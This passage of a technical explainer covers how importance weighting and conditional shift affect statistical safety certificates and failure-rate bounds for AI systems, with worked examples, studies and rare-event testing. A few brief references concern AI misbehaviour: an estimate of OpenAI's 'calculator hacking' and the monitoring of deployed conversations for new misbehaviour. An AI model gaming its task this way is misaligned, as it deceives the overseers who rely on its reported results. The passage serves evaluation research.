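R(Q) − R(P) = ( E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P] ) + E_S[ r_Q − r_P ] + ( E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q] ).

Only the mix of inputs changes in the first and last terms. In the middle term the mix stays fixed and the failure rates change, so that term is the part due to conditional shift.

At site B, the increase of 8.8 percentage points splits into terms of 0.7, 2.5 and 5.6 points. The middle term measures how much the relation changed on shared inputs, which can be much less than the error in a weighted certificate. Here the weighted estimate is off by 6 points, and the middle term is only 2.5 because hard inputs make up half of deployment but 20.6% of the shared distribution.

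Cai and colleagues checked the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, without using education, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to conditional shift, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in the mix of inputs. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, they trained the model on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under. The method found almost no conditional shift (0.3 points), and retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

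They also applied the method to domain-adversarial training, with satellite images from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target. Here the inputs in the formula are the network's features.

| Part of the accuracy loss | Ordinary network | Domain-adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| Change in features, source to shared | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Conditional shift given the features | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
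| Change in features, shared to target | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |

As designed, matching removed most of the loss from changed features. But the distribution of outcomes given the features now differed between source and target, and the network did no better on the target than the ordinary one.

### Census, taxi and accident data

The broadest evidence comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which benchmarks 22 algorithms on five datasets of census and traffic records. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on data from one place or period, tested them on data from another, and split the losses using Cai and colleagues' method. The table gives seven of their cases.

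| Prediction task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
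| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

The last case is artificial. Liu and colleagues resampled Californians by age because they wanted an example of strong covariate shift and their natural shifts did not supply one. Among 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half the loss in 87% of pairs. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%.)

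These pairs all had large losses, so the result concerns what causes large losses, not how common conditional shift is among all changes of place. Most of the shifts are between places. In the one case in the table where only time passed, the shift was mainly in the mix of inputs, which is mildly encouraging for a developer who moves from one release to the next in the same market.

Conditional shift also made source accuracy less useful for choosing a model. Liu and colleagues compared thousands of model configurations and found that source accuracy explained 84% of the variance in target accuracy under the artificial age shift, but only 19% under the shift from California to Puerto Rico.

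Later work has not overturned the finding. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the same study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Conditional shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 shifts between places from three census datasets, and likewise traces conditional shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders.

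Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person would need to assign the label. This is plausible when the task is to name the animal in a photograph, but less reassuring for a chatbot, whose failures also depend on the system around the prompt.

### Experiments repeated at other sites

Researchers who repeat an experiment elsewhere try hard to keep everything the same, so their data should be favourable to the covariate shift assumption. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used two large replication projects in psychology and the social sciences, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis and each pair of sites, they did the following:

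1. Treat one site as the source, with full data, and the other as the target, with only the participants' recorded characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology.
2. Adjust the source result for the difference in these characteristics.
3. Compute an interval that should contain the target site's own result 95% of the time if covariate shift holds.
4. Check whether it does.

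The adjusted intervals contained the target result less than 95% of the time in both projects. They sometimes did worse than intervals that ignored the shift, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. In one of the projects, the organisers had invited laboratories whose participants they expected to show the original effect, and coverage was still below 95%.

Jin and colleagues note that an earlier study found this kind of adjustment unbiased when averaged over many sites. Both findings can be true, since errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but a developer who deploys at one site is still exposed to the error at that site.

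This evidence concerns the effects of psychological treatments, and a handful of demographic variables may be poor predictors of who responds to them. Neither it nor the census studies measured failure rates of language models. But both weaken the case for assuming covariate shift just because the recorded inputs look thorough.

### Adding variables to the input

If missing variables cause conditional shift, the obvious fix is to record them. Liu and colleagues tried this for California and Puerto Rico. Their model went wrong mostly on college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education, where command of English may affect pay, so they added English proficiency from the census records. Adding it reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so no general list of variables makes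 the relation stable.

Each added variable also makes overlap harder to achieve. Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent on requests to tidy a shared folder, and users in deployment type exactly the same requests. In nearly all the tests, the agent only has permission to read files and propose changes, but in most of deployment it can delete them.

| Permission | Share of tests | Share of deployment | Failure rate |
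|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 98% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Can delete | 2% | 60% | 3% |

If the evaluator defines the input as the prompt alone, every weight is 1 and overlap is perfect. Her estimate of the failure rate is 0.16%, but the true rate in deployment is 1.84%. The failure rate for the same prompt has risen more than elevenfold, which is a conditional shift.

If she includes the permission to delete in the input, the relation is stable and the weighted estimate is right. But tests with that permission have a weight of 30, so 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of only about 550. If she had never tested with that permission, her tests would not cover 60% of deployment, and the best upper bound would be just over 60%.

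Besides permissions, the agent's tools, the contents of the folder, the earlier conversation and the user's expertise may also affect whether the same prompt leads to harm. A mismatched test environment caused most of OpenAI's error on calculator hacking. But recording all these variables could make the weights useless, as in the example with 100 slightly shifted features.

The tester faces the same choice between coarse and fine categories as she did with uncovered inputs. Running more tests with the permissions and tools that deployment will use makes this choice easier, and helps more than any reweighting of tests that lack them.

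### Allowing for a limited change

Instead of assuming that the relation stays the same, a tester can assume that it changes by at most a stated amount and report how her bound depends on that amount. This is called sensitivity analysis. One version limits the odds of failure, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. Suppose that for every input, the odds in deployment are at most Γ times the odds in the source, and let U be an ordinary weighted certificate. Then, with the same probability as the original certificate,

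R(Q) ≤ Γ · U / ( 1 + (Γ − 1) · U ).

The proof is short:

1. The assumption about odds means that r_Q(x) is at most Γ · r_P(x) / ( 1 + (Γ − 1) · r_P(x) ).
2. This expression rises ever more slowly as r_P(x) grows. By Jensen's inequality, its average over target inputs is at most its value at the average r_P(x).
3. The average of r_P(x) over target inputs is the weighted source risk, which the certificate limits to U.

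With the 6.1% certificate from the routine/hard example, the bound is as follows.

| Largest increase in the odds (Γ) | Upper bound on target risk |
|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift holds) | 6.1% |
| 1.5 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 16.3% |
| 21 | 57.7% |

At site B, the odds of failure on hard inputs rose by a factor of 2.9, so a tester who allowed for a factor of 3 would have issued a valid bound. The bound would have been well above the true failure rate of 10.5%, because it also allows for routine inputs getting worse. The tester can also start from the regulator's limit and calculate how much the odds can rise before the limit is exceeded. If the limit is 10%, the certificate holds as long as the odds rise by no more than a factor of 1.7, and the tester and regulator can then discuss whether the rise is likely to stay within that factor.

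Lou and Luo add their allowance for conditional shift to the certificate instead of multiplying the odds. If the failure probability rose by at most 5 percentage points on every input, a certificate of 6.1% would become 11.1%. An additive allowance is easy to explain, but for a system that should fail once in 100,000 uses, 5 points would be far larger than everything else in the certificate.

With either form, the tester must choose how large a change to allow for, and a cautious choice can make the result useless. Jin and colleagues tried intervals that allow for the worst conditional shift within a limit on KL divergence. These contained the target result often enough but were very wide, even though the researchers had set the limit using data that a tester would not normally have.

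### Using the visible shift as a guide

Jin and colleagues found a less arbitrary way to choose the allowance. They measured covariate shift by t, the typical difference between the source and target averages of the recorded variables, in standard deviations. (More exactly, t is the square root of the mean squared difference.) They measured conditional shift in similar units, dividing the error left after adjustment by s, the standard deviation of whatever the recorded variables fail to explain in the source. In both projects, the second measure was usually smaller than the first. So they used the interval

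adjusted estimate ± t · s,

which needs no outcomes from the target. It reached about 95% coverage for most hypotheses and was much narrower than the worst-case interval.

The method is useful for failure rates only when the shift is small. In the routine/hard example, s is 12.8 percentage points. If the share of hard inputs rises from 10% to 13%, t is 0.1, the weighted estimate is 1.9%, and the upper limit is about 3.2% before allowing for sampling error. If the share rises to 50%, t is 1.33 and the limit is 21.5%.

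Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent random disturbances to the population affect both recorded and unrecorded variables. Even with many uncorrelated recorded variables, the model guarantees only that conditional shift stays below covariate shift about two thirds of the time. The 95% is therefore an empirical result from these two projects. With a single recorded variable, as in the example, the guarantee would be even weaker.

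They warn against applying the method where someone has changed the design, for instance by recruiting students at one site and middle-aged people at another. A safety benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts is such a change. Two consecutive months of traffic suit the method better, at least if the developer has not changed the product in between.

Jin and colleagues also estimated the ratio between the two kinds of shift from other hypotheses tested at the same sites, and coverage was again close to 95%. A developer who has graded samples from several earlier releases could do something similar, though a handful of releases would give only a rough estimate.

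### Labels from deployment

A random sample of graded cases from deployment tests the assumption directly, and it can be small if the change is large. With 200 graded cases, the tester should expect 9 failures at site A and 21 at site B. If she flags a problem at 15 or more failures, she will wrongly flag site A about 4% of the time and miss the problem at site B about 6% of the time. Smaller changes take many more graded cases to detect. She needs about 2,800 to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the failure rate from 4.5% to 5.5%.

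An alarm could mean that the weights are wrong or that the relation has changed. She can tell which by comparing failure rates within each kind of input. Among 100 hard inputs, she should see about 8 failures if the relation is stable and about 20 at site B.

Choosing which cases to label also helps. Liu and colleagues gave five learning methods 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico, and accuracy improved more when the examples came from the group with the largest conditional shift than when they came from the whole population. However, they had already needed target labels to find that group.

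Once she has enough deployment labels, she no longer needs the weighted tests. If 29 of 640 randomly chosen deployment cases are failures, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 6.1%, the same as the certificate from 10,000 weighted source tests. She would need about 2,000 labels to match the 5.3% limit from rejection sampling. The same method would also give a valid limit at site B, where 640 labels would put it at roughly 13%.

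Weighting is still useful before anyone has used the system, and where outcomes are slow or expensive to establish. It may also be needed for very low failure rates, since showing directly that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 graded cases with no failures. For failure rates of a few per cent, a limited release with several hundred graded cases is usually a better test. But if the early users differ from later ones, or have different tools or permissions, the tester will again have to assume that the relation between input and outcome stays the same when the release widens.

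## Does weighting change what a neural network learns?

A developer can also put the weights into the training loss to try to make the model fail less often in deployment. This works for simple models, and the theory behind it is more than 25 years old. For neural networks, the effect depends on how long training runs, the regularisation and the loss function, and it can disappear.

### When the model is too simple

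Suppose the input x is 0, 1 or 2, the outcome is x², and the developer fits a straight line by least squares. No line passes through all three points, so any line has some error, and the weights influence how large the error is at each point.

| x | Outcome | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 10% | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
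| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

Weighting cuts the mean squared error on the target from 0.49 to 0.19 but raises it on the source. A developer who expects the wrong deployment mix can therefore end up with a worse model than she would have without weights.

If she adds an x² term, the curve fits all three points exactly, whatever positive weights she uses. With noisy data the weights would still change the fit a little, but only by changing how much influence each noisy case has. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* showed that when the model can represent the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted methods in large samples. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short explanation of why training on the source is enough:

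1. At any single input, the true distribution of outcomes has the lowest expected log loss. Any other distribution does worse by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative.
2. The true parameters therefore minimise the expected loss at every input.
3. They also minimise the average over any mix of inputs, including both the source and the target.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to all algorithms. They proved that the excess target loss of unweighted maximum likelihood is of the order of

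Tr( I_Q · I_P⁻¹ ) / n,

and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the expected loss on each distribution reacts to a change in the parameters. The result needs no limit on the density ratio.

In linear regression with d independent features of variance 1 in the source, a target with the same variances and a total shift of length a gives a trace of a² + d. In the earlier example, each of 100 features shifts by half a standard deviation, so a² is 25 and the trace rises from 100 to 125. The learner needs about 25% more data. A tester who used weighting to grade a model under the same shift would need tens of billions of source cases for each target case, by the usual effective sample size.

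Learning requires so much less data because the linear form lets the model extrapolate. If the rule is linear everywhere, source data determine it even for inputs that almost never occur in the source. The data cannot confirm that the rule holds for those inputs, so the theorem helps a developer choose a training method but does not provide a certificate.

Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are expressive enough to count as approximately well-specified, but their theorem doesn't cover such models. It assumes that the training loss has a single minimum (a condition they relax in one example) and that the Fisher information is invertible. Neural networks usually violate both conditions because many parameter settings give identical predictions. Ge and colleagues also mention earlier work on kernel regression, a more flexible kind of model, where unweighted training can be provably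 suboptimal.

### Weighting by halves

A developer can make a weighted fit more stable by replacing w(x) with w(x)^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and λ = 1 gives full weighting. In the straight-line example, λ = ½ reduces the target error to 0.25, which is about four fifths of the improvement from full weighting. The effective sample size is 76% of the data, compared with 40% under full weighting.

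The best exponent depends on the noise, the sample size and how wrong the model is, and the developer doesn't know all of these exactly. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at each of several exponents and average the fits. They choose the mixture using labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. When the linear model is wrong, their average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of the candidates. When it is right, a penalty moves the mixture towards the unweighted fit. The developer therefore doesn't have to know in advance whether the linear model is right, but the theory covers only linear models with a fixed number of terms.

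### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked how importance weighting affects a model flexible enough to fit every training case. They weighted two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and tracked how the predictions changed during training. In their main experiment, they trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

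Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network called dogs. The effect then faded. After 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed about as often, at 78%. (The first figure uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some random variation.)

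Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern with BERT, a 2018 language model, which they trained to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 to settle. So the weights would still have mattered when most developers stop training.

Other choices in training changed the result:

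- **L2 regularisation**, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect of the weights.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the signals between layers, seemed to preserve some of it. A residual network still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but the response disappeared when the researchers removed this step.
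- **Early stopping** kept the benefit of weighting in a test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, where the benefit wore off as training went on.
- **Sub-sampling** had a lasting effect. When the researchers discarded examples of one class, the network predicted that class less often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

These experiments weighted classes, so they concern label shift rather than covariate shift. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of the work and found that the effect on cats and dogs vanished after about 230 epochs. Vo also tested a covariate shift by training a network to separate animals from vehicles while the proportion of cats to dogs changed. All three training methods scored about 50.3% on the validation data, roughly chance, so the test provides little evidence about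 weighting.

### Why the weights fade

A pair of training cases is enough to show the mechanism. Case A has features (1, 0) and label +1, and case B has features (0, −1) and label −1. A linear classifier computes a·x₁ + b·x₂ and predicts +1 when the result is positive, so it gets both cases right whenever a and b are positive. With the exponential loss, which closely resembles the logistic loss for cases the model already gets right, the weighted training loss is

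w_A · e^(−a) + w_B · e^(−b).

No finite a and b minimise this, because doubling both always lowers the loss further. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing them. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, it reaches

a = ln(1 + w_A · t) and b = ln(1 + w_B · t)

after training time t. Only the ratio of a to b determines the decision boundary. The table follows the boundary when A has a weight of 256 and B a weight of 1. At 0° the boundary would run straight through B, and at 45° it lies midway between the two cases.

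| Training time | a | b | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 7° |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 29° |
| 1,000,000 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 36° |
| 10¹² | 33.2 | 27.6 | 40° |

The gap between a and b settles at ln 256, or 5.5, while a and b grow without limit. The gap therefore matters less and less, and the boundary approaches 45°, as it would with any other positive weights. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training cases. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason why weights can't move it. Giving a case a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it, and extra copies don't change the distances to the boundary.

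Convergence is very slow, however. In this example, getting within one degree of the midpoint would take a training time of about 10⁶⁸. A developer can't tell from the limit alone whether the weights will still matter when she stops training, and for real networks she has to find out by experiment.

The example also shows what L2 regularisation does. Adding a penalty of ½c(a² + b²) stops a and b from growing, so the boundary stops before reaching the midpoint. It stops at 27° with c = 0.001 and at 16° with c = 0.1. The importance weights are the same in both cases, but their effect depends on c, which is unrelated to the difference between source and target. Byrd and Lipton raised this objection, saying they knew of no principled way to choose a penalty or stopping time that would produce the right correction. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters, which fits their finding that it made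 no difference.

### What later theory added

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that a linear classifier trained on separable data converges to the maximum-margin boundary for any weights between fixed positive limits. The distance from that boundary shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is training time. Training converges faster when the weights emphasise cases near the boundary, which need not be the cases that are common in deployment. If no line can separate the data, some errors are unavoidable and the weights still affect which boundary the classifier learns, as in the straight-line example.

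They also bounded the target error of a neural network. For any chosen margin γ, the bound adds the weighted share of training cases with a margin below γ to a term proportional to

√( mean of w² ) / ( γ · √n ),

plus a smaller sampling term. The w here is the true density ratio, whatever weights the developer used in training. With 100 shifted features, its root mean square is about 270,000, so the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. This result doesn't assume that the network has the right form, so it doesn't get the cheap extrapolation that Ge and colleagues' theorem allows.

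*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) makes a broader negative argument that includes methods that change the weights during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) For example, under squared loss, with each case's label (+1 for A and −1 for B) as its target score, gradient descent reaches a = 1 − e^(−w_A·t) and b = 1 − e^(−w_B·t). Both approach 1, so the weights affect the path of training but not its limit, and their effect disappears exponentially fast instead of logarithmically.

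Wang and colleagues disagreed that flexible models make weighting pointless. They blamed the loss function, and proposed one that falls like 1/(margin)^α for well-classified cases instead of exponentially. Training then converges to the direction that minimises

Σ w_i / (margin of case i)^α,

which does depend on the weights. In the two-case example with α = 1, the ratio of a to b converges to the cube root of the ratio of the weights. With weights of 256 and 1 that is 6.3, and the boundary stays at 9° however long training continues.

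Because of the cube root, the weight needed to correct for class imbalance can be far larger than the importance weight. Suppose one class has ten times as many training cases as the other, and the two will be equally common in deployment. In the very high-dimensional setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, each minority case needs about ten times the margin of a majority case, and therefore a weight of about 1,000, although the correct importance weight relative to the majority is only 10. They proved that weights close to the cube of the imbalance ratio make the test error vanish in large samples, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth.

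In experiments on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, by up to 9% in test accuracy. This shows that weights can have a lasting effect on a flexible network. But the weights that worked best in theory were not density ratios, so a developer who uses this loss is tuning the decision boundary and can't rely on the weighting identity as evidence that the result is right. The negative results still apply to the losses most developers use.

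### Language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences between pairs of replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. It defines a reply's reward as a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a reference model. It then applies a logistic loss to the preferred reply's reward minus the rejected reply's.

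*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds weights to this loss. Each weight is the joint probability of the prompt, both replies and the preference label in deployment, divided by the same probability in training. The weights can therefore correct for changes in people's preferences, which ordinary covariate-shift weights cannot, as well as for changes in their prompts. The method requires a small set of labelled preference data from deployment.

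The method builds on *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020), which re-estimates the weights during training from the network's own outputs:

1. Run the current model on a batch of training data and on the small deployment set.
2. Reduce each example to its DPO loss, or to the rewards of its two replies.
3. Estimate the density ratio between the two sets of numbers.
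4. Use the ratios to weight the training loss, update the model and repeat.

Reducing a whole conversation to one or two numbers avoids the problems of high-dimensional weights, but the weighting doesn't correct for differences that don't show up in those numbers.

The researchers describe three tests in a poster on the work. Each training set mixed relevant data with data less suited to the deployment.

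| Goal | Training data | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless replies | Helpful replies, some of them harmful | Helpful, harmless replies |
| Science questions | Science and science fiction | Science |
| Indian cultural preferences | American and Indian preference labels | Indian preference labels |

Overall, weighting improved the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's reply, by about 4% over standard DPO. The gain was smaller in the cultural test, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of density ratio estimator made little difference. The improvement is useful but modest, and a win rate doesn't measure how often the model will produce something harmful.

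DPO uses a logistic loss, and on separable data the effect of importance weights on this kind of loss fades as training continues. The BERT result suggests that this may not matter in a short fine-tuning run, but a developer who trains for longer should check whether the weights still have any effect.

Training can also create a shift, because the model's replies drift away from those that people originally judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weights to correct the reward model for this drift. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) multiplies the loss of DPO and similar methods by a ratio that accounts for the reference model's distribution, and clips large values to reduce variance. As in off-policy evaluation, both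 probabilities in the ratio are known, but the ratio can become extreme for long replies.

### Training weights and safety claims

A developer's report that she trained with the right weights does not bound the target risk. Two developers could use identical weights and get different failure rates because one trained for longer or chose a stronger penalty. A low weighted loss on the training data does not bound the target risk either, because a network that fits every training case has a weighted training error of zero for every possible target distribution.

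None of this affects weighted evaluation on fresh test cases, since the bounds for a fixed model hold however the developer trained it.

A problem can still arise if the developer uses the same estimated weights for training and testing. In the earlier example, all the hard inputs in deployment were medical, and weights that distinguished only routine from hard inputs made the reported failure rate too low. In training, the same weights would give medical cases half the emphasis they need. The model would be trained too little on the same inputs that the test undercounts, so a good weighted score would not show that the training had worked.

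## Can a bound on the average rule out rare catastrophes?

A certificate puts an upper bound on the average failure rate in deployment. That is enough for a system that sorts documents, where ten mistakes do about ten times as much harm as one. For a system that might help someone make a chemical weapon or delete a hospital's records, people want to know whether the failure will happen at all, which depends on the number of uses as well as the failure rate.

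If each use fails with probability r and there are N uses, the expected number of failures is r · N. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is about 1 − e^(−r·N). At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. Keeping the probability of even one failure below 1% over a billion uses requires a rate below 1 in 100 billion.

### How many tests a low rate requires

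Suppose a tester runs n source tests, sees no failures and knows that no weight is above B.

1. Rejection sampling leaves her about n/B independent draws from the target.
2. If the target risk is r, the probability that none of these draws is a failure is (1 − r)^(n/B), or about e^(−r·n/B).
3. With 95% confidence, she can rule out every r for which this probability is below 5%. That is every r for which r · n/B is above ln 20, or 3.0.

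Her upper bound is therefore

R(Q) ≤ 3B/n.

She gets the same result if she bounds the source risk by 3/n and multiplies by B. She can't do much better without knowing where failures occur, because they might all fall on the inputs with the largest weight. In the routine/hard example, 10,000 tests with no failures give a bound of 0.15%. Using the effective sample size of 3,600 would give 0.08%, but that is too low if the system fails only on hard inputs, since just 1,000 of the tests were hard.

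The table shows how many tests without a failure she needs and how many failures each rate would produce at 10 million uses a day.

| Rate to certify | No shift | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 100 | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 million | 300 million | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 15 billion | 300 billion | 4 a year |

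If a test reveals a catastrophic failure, the developer will want to fix it. The repaired model is a different model, so strictly speaking, she has to start counting tests again.

Other parts of a certificate are also too coarse for rates this low. In the earlier example, the tester could add 1.5 percentage points to her bound to account for the 1.5% of deployment that clipping removed, but that is 15,000 times a limit of one in a million. To show that uncovered kinds of input make up less than a millionth of deployment, she would have to examine 3 million deployment inputs and recognise every new kind among them. The limit on the weights must hold even for groups of inputs that make up only a few millionths of deployment, and she may have no examples of these groups to estimate their weights from.

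Testing on deployment traffic keeps the weights near 1, but it can still miss rare failures. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. If it doesn't appear, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3 in a million, thirty times the true rate. Their registered threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003%. At 10 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 300 times a day.

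They suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the bias. They add that this might still miss failures that arise from a new model's new abilities, if old conversations rarely involve those abilities.

### Drawing tests where failures are likely

This suggestion is importance sampling. The tester fills her test set with dangerous situations and gives each one a weight far below 1, because such situations are much rarer in deployment than in the test set.

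Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, and all the failures occur in a danger zone that makes up 1 in 10,000 deployment inputs. The system fails on 1% of the inputs in that zone. To estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, ordinary testing needs about 100 failures, and so about 100 million tests.

Now suppose she draws half her tests from the danger zone. Each test there has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and each test elsewhere has a weight of about 2. With 20,000 tests she can expect 10,000 in the danger zone and 100 failures. The failures' weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. The standard error is again about 10%, but she needs only 1/5,000 as many tests.

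The ideal source would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in deployment. Every test would then have a weight equal to the target risk, so a single test would give that risk exactly. But to construct this source, the tester would have to know where all the failures are.

The method is dangerous when the tester is wrong about where failures occur. Suppose she has never thought of a second kind of input, which makes up 1 in 100,000 deployment inputs and causes the system to fail half the time. The true failure rate is then 6 in a million. Her 10,000 tests outside the danger zone have only about a 5% chance of including such a failure. Otherwise, she will report a rate of about 1 in a million with a standard error of 0.1 in a million, and her data will contain no sign that the true rate is six times as high.

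Her estimate is still unbiased because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. If she sees one of the unexpected failures, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. But she runs the test only once, so she will most likely get a precise-looking number that is too low.

A valid certificate has to allow for failures outside the danger zone. After 10,000 tests there with no failures, she can conclude only that the failure rate there is below 300 in a million. Importance sampling therefore cut the number of tests she needed for her estimate by a factor of 5,000 but did little to lower her upper bound. To get a bound near one in a million, she needs a separate argument that failures outside the danger zone are rarer than that.

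In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn that when testers can't analyse a system's inner workings, importance sampling can underestimate its risk without any diagnostic revealing the error. Their method trains a neural network to recognise the set of situations that lead to failure, then uses the most probable points in that set, called "dominating points", to decide where to sample. In a later version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) say the method provides a "relaxed efficiency certificate", which allows accurate estimation of bounds on the failure probability. They demonstrate it on tests of driving algorithms, among other examples. Estimating bounds is sensible because a safety case can tolerate an overestimate. But a tester who learns the failure set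 from examples still needs a reason to believe that the learned set leaves out no important failures.

### Accelerated driving tests

In a simulated driving test, the tester controls the other cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used recorded traffic to model how people normally drive. They then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and with what probability.

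As in off-policy evaluation, the weight of each test drive is a product of probability ratios. Each time step adds a ratio for the other cars' moves, so long drives could have extreme weights. Feng and colleagues limit the problem by letting the other cars drive normally except at a few critical moments, so nearly all the ratios are 1. They also train the network only on critical moments, which leaves out 99.76% of the time steps in simulated trips of 25 kilometres.

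The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

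In the track tests, a real car's automated driving system received simulated traffic as input, so the car braked and steered in response to virtual vehicles.

On the two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed in 0.32% of accelerated tests, compared with 0.000016% of ordinary ones, so each accelerated crash counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from ordinary simulation, within the precision of the experiment.

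In one variant of the method, the network collected its own training data as it learned. The crash rate in the test rose steadily during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate ended up below the true crash rate. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had also run 234 million ordinary simulations. A developer who uses accelerated testing because ordinary testing is impractical would not have that comparison, and nobody could drive the real car through 25 million ordinary tests.

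The estimate is unbiased only if the accelerated test has some chance of producing every situation that could cause a crash in normal traffic. This is the overlap condition, restricted to failures. The study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out conditions such as weather. Any crashes caused by fog would be missing from both the ordinary and the accelerated simulation, so the two would still agree.

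### Waymo's crash record

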